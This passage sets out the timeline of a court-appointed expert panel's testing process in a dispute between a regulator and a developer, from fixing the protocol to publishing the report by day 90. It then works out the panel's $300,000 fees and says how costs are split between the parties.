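| 10 | The panel fixes the test protocol after hearing objections |
| 50 | Testing ends |
| 60 | The parties receive the draft |
| 70 | They question the members at a one-day hearing |
| 90 | The panel publishes its report |

If each of the five panel members works 120 hours at $500 an hour, the fees come to $300,000, plus the cost of the tests. The regulator and the developer each pay half at first, and the judge can shift the cost to the loser. If the panel can't answer a question by day 90, it tells the judge, who decides the point on the burden of proof instead of giving the panel more time.
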